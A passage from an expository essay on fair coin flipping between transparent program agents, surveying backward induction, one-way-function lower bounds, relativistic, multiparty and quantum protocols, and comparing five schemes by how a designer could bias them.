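The same method, called backward induction, works for any rule under which the conversation must end after a fixed number of messages and both sides see every message. We first mark each finished conversation with its colour. We then mark each position one message earlier with the colour its speaker wants if some message leads to that colour, and with the other colour if not. We repeat this back to the start, where the mark shows which agent can force its colour. *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Colbeck, 2006) uses this argument to show that in any exchange of ordinary messages, one side can always win with certainty if it has unlimited computing power.

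Private coins don't change this, because they can affect the conversation only through the messages their owner sends, and a winning strategy includes a reply to every possible message. In Blum's coin flip by telephone, Bob picks two primes at random and keeps them private, but with unlimited computing power, Alice could factor their product and open her commitment either way.

### Finding the winning strategy

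The winning strategy may exist but be too hard to find. A hundred one-bit messages allow about 10³⁰ conversations, too many for anyone to mark one by one. Blum's protocol relies on this difficulty.

Berman, Haitner and Tentes (2021) prove in *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* that one-way functions must exist for even a weak guarantee to be possible, such as one that only stops a cheat with realistic computing power from getting its way more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The same holds for weak flips and for any other fixed limit below 100 per cent. Cryptographers already knew that one-way functions are enough for flips with negligible bias, if the honest side needn't accept a result after the other quits. If it must, Cleve's bound applies. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

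The proof builds a cheat that doesn't search the whole tree. Before each message, the cheat considers the ways in which the conversation could continue honestly and end in its colour. It picks one of them at random and sends the first message of that continuation. In the three-message game, four conversations end in green, and three of those open with 1. A therefore opens with 1 three times in four, and can then always reach green. If it opens with 0, it reaches green only when B replies 1. Its chance of green is

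¾ + ¼ × ½ = 7/8.

A can then repeat the trick. It considers how the conversation would continue if A were already cheating this way, and again picks at random among the continuations that end in green. This raises the chance of green to 13/14, and another repetition raises it to 25/26.

Picking a random continuation is hard because it means finding coin tosses that could have produced the messages so far, which requires running a function backwards. If one-way functions don't exist, a cheat can do this efficiently for typical conversations. Berman and colleagues show that a modified cheat, which plays honestly once the result is nearly settled, then needs only a fixed number of repetitions to bring one side's chance of forcing the bit as close to certainty as it likes. They leave open whether a protocol whose protection shrinks towards zero as its security settings increase would also require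 one-way functions.

Samin's puzzle sets no limit on computing power, and its agents need a great deal of it to simulate each other's surroundings. Even if their power were limited, a one-way function would help only an agent with a secret to protect, and A has none. With limited power, transparent agents could at most create a delay by using distant digits or slow functions, and this would protect A only if B's designer had too little time to finish the computation.

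### Moving before the other side can know

Backward induction also fails if both sides must move before either can learn the other's move. Colbeck describes a flip that uses the speed of light to ensure this. Alice and Bob each station a colleague at a second site. At an agreed moment, Alice sends a random bit to Bob at the first site, while Bob's colleague sends a random bit to Alice's colleague at the second. Each recipient checks that the bit arrived too soon for its sender to have heard from the other site. The two sides then XOR the bits, and neither can bias the result at all. Light takes about 10 microseconds to travel between sites 3 kilometres apart, so the parties would use machines to exchange the bits.

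Physicists have tested related commitment methods. Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*, report that a single exchange can keep a value committed for 15 milliseconds between agents as far apart as Geneva and Singapore, and that an experiment with many rounds kept a value committed for 24 hours. They warn that such schemes rely on trusted positioning and timing, which an attacker might be able to falsify.

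The speed of light delays news of Alice's bit but doesn't stop someone from predicting it. Colbeck assumes that nobody can observe anything inside another party's laboratory, and considers cryptography pointless without that assumption. B can see everything inside A, so B's designer could know A's bit long before A sends it. Samin's agents are also in unconnected worlds, with no common clock and no distance for a signal to cross. In a program game, however, simultaneous submission serves the same purpose as the two sites, as long as each designer can toss a coin in private.

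### Bringing in other players

A and B might ask other agents to help them flip. Computer scientists study this in the full-information model, in which any number of players with unlimited computing power toss private coins and send every message over one public channel. In each round, cheaters can hear the honest players' messages before choosing their own. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) gives a lemma by Michael Saks that extends backward induction to this setting. However we divide the players into two groups, either the first group can force a 0 or the second can force a 1.

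It follows that no protocol can withstand cheating by half of the players, which means one cheater when there are only two players. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues, 2025) notes that extra rounds and longer messages don't change this.

With three players, one cheat no longer has complete control. Dodis describes a way to choose a leader that we can apply to A, B and a third agent, C. A picks B or C at random. The agent it picks then names A as leader with probability 1/3, and otherwise names the agent that is neither A nor itself. Each of the three becomes leader with probability 1/3, and a single cheat can't raise its own chance, because no agent can name itself. Let the leader toss a coin for the colour. If only B cheats, the chance of purple is at most

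⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.

Larger groups can do better. If n players each toss a coin and take the majority, it takes around √n cheats to have much effect on the result. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, report that other protocols can withstand any fixed share of cheats below one half. But those guarantees assume that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. Haitner and Karidi-Heller prove that in any protocol, an attacker who can choose along the way needs to corrupt only about √n players, up to factors that grow slowly with n, to make one of the two values almost certain. Ignoring those factors, that is about a thousand players out of a million.

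All of this depends on coins that nobody can foresee. Without them, a third program c is only another input to the function, and B's designer can read a and c and then look for a b that makes f(a, b, c) purple. A trusted outsider with an unforeseeable coin would solve the problem, but Samin excludes outside sources of randomness.

### Quantum messages

Quantum physics lets a sender hide information even from someone with unlimited computing power. Measuring a quantum message one way destroys what a different measurement would have revealed, and nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The players therefore lack the full knowledge of earlier messages that backward induction requires.

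Colbeck's thesis includes a protocol of this kind. Alice prepares two pairs of entangled particles and sends Bob one particle from each pair. Particles entangled in this way give matching results when measured in the same way, and each result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Bob chooses one pair for the flip, and they each measure their half of it to get the bit. Alice then sends Bob her half of the other pair so he can test whether she prepared it honestly.

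Bob can cheat by measuring both of his particles first and then choosing a pair that gives the bit he wants. He fails only if both pairs give the wrong bit, so he succeeds with probability 3/4. B's designer has the same chance with two drafts. Alice can also reach 3/4 by preparing a different state and risking failure in the test.

No quantum protocol for a strong flip can do much better. Alexei Kitaev proved that P_A × P_B ≥ ½, where P_A and P_B are the highest probabilities with which a cheating Alice and a cheating Bob can force a given result (as stated in Ambainis, *Lower bound for a class of weak quantum coin flipping protocols*). At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/√2 or more, about 70.7 per cent. Aharonov, Chailloux and colleagues (2014) report in *A simpler proof of existence of quantum weak coin flipping* that two of them, André Chailloux and Iordanis Kerenidis,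 had earlier found protocols that come as close to this limit as desired.

Kitaev's limit doesn't apply to weak flips. Carlos Mochon proved in 2007 that quantum protocols can bring the bias of a weak flip as close to zero as the players like. His 80-page proof didn't give an explicit protocol, and Aharonov and colleagues described it as one of the least understood results in the field. According to Bozzio and colleagues, the first explicit construction came in 2019. Ambainis notes that a bias of exactly zero is impossible even for weak flips.

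A small bias requires many rounds of messages. Miller (2019), in *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, proves that a protocol with bias ε needs at least exp(Ω(1/√ε)) rounds, so cutting the bias to a hundredth of its size makes the exponent in this bound ten times as large. Bozzio and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration of a weak flip over a few kilometres of optical fibre, but it used a simple protocol, and nobody has yet shown how to lower the bias in practice by adding rounds.

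A and B need only a weak flip for one sky, so Mochon's result would suit them if they could use it. But they have no channel for sending particles to each other. The security proofs also assume, as Bozzio and colleagues put it, that no party can access another's storage or devices, but B can inspect all of A's. And if A could make a quantum measurement whose result B couldn't foresee, A would have an unpredictable source, which the puzzle rules out.

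### The five schemes compared

| Scheme | What is hidden | Who has the decisive last move | What each side must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed choices | Each side's bit, until both open | A side that learns the other's bit before fixing its own | That nobody could read or predict its bit in time | B's designer runs A, learns its bit and builds the winning answer into B |
| Agreed ignorance | A block of each program, which the other agent chooses not to read | A designer who reads the other block before finishing their own | That the other designer didn't look, as well as the other agent | B's designer flips one bit in B's block |
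| Uncomputed digits | The value of each digit, until somebody computes it | A designer who can compute the other digit before finishing | That the other designer lacked the time, the computing power or a shortcut | B's designer computes A's digit and picks one of the right parity for B |
| Hashed programs | The result, until both texts are final | The designer who makes the last edit | That the other designer couldn't test drafts against the final text | B's designer tries two drafts on average |
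| Hashed question | Nothing | Whoever chooses the rule, the wording or the question | That nobody chose these for the answer they give | B's designer favours a procedure that gives purple, or builds a B that refuses to lose |

An XOR of several bits is fair if one of them is an independent fair toss, so XORing the results of all five schemes can help against a designer who lacked time. If B's designer can compute the other four bits but not A's digit, they can't tell which draft of B will win.

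Combining the schemes makes matters worse against a designer who has read A and had enough time. The combined bit is a function of a and b, so the designer can keep trying drafts of B until the bit comes out purple. No draft of B could change the bit from the hashed question alone, but once the agents XOR it with a hash of their two programs, B's designer can change the result by adding a space.
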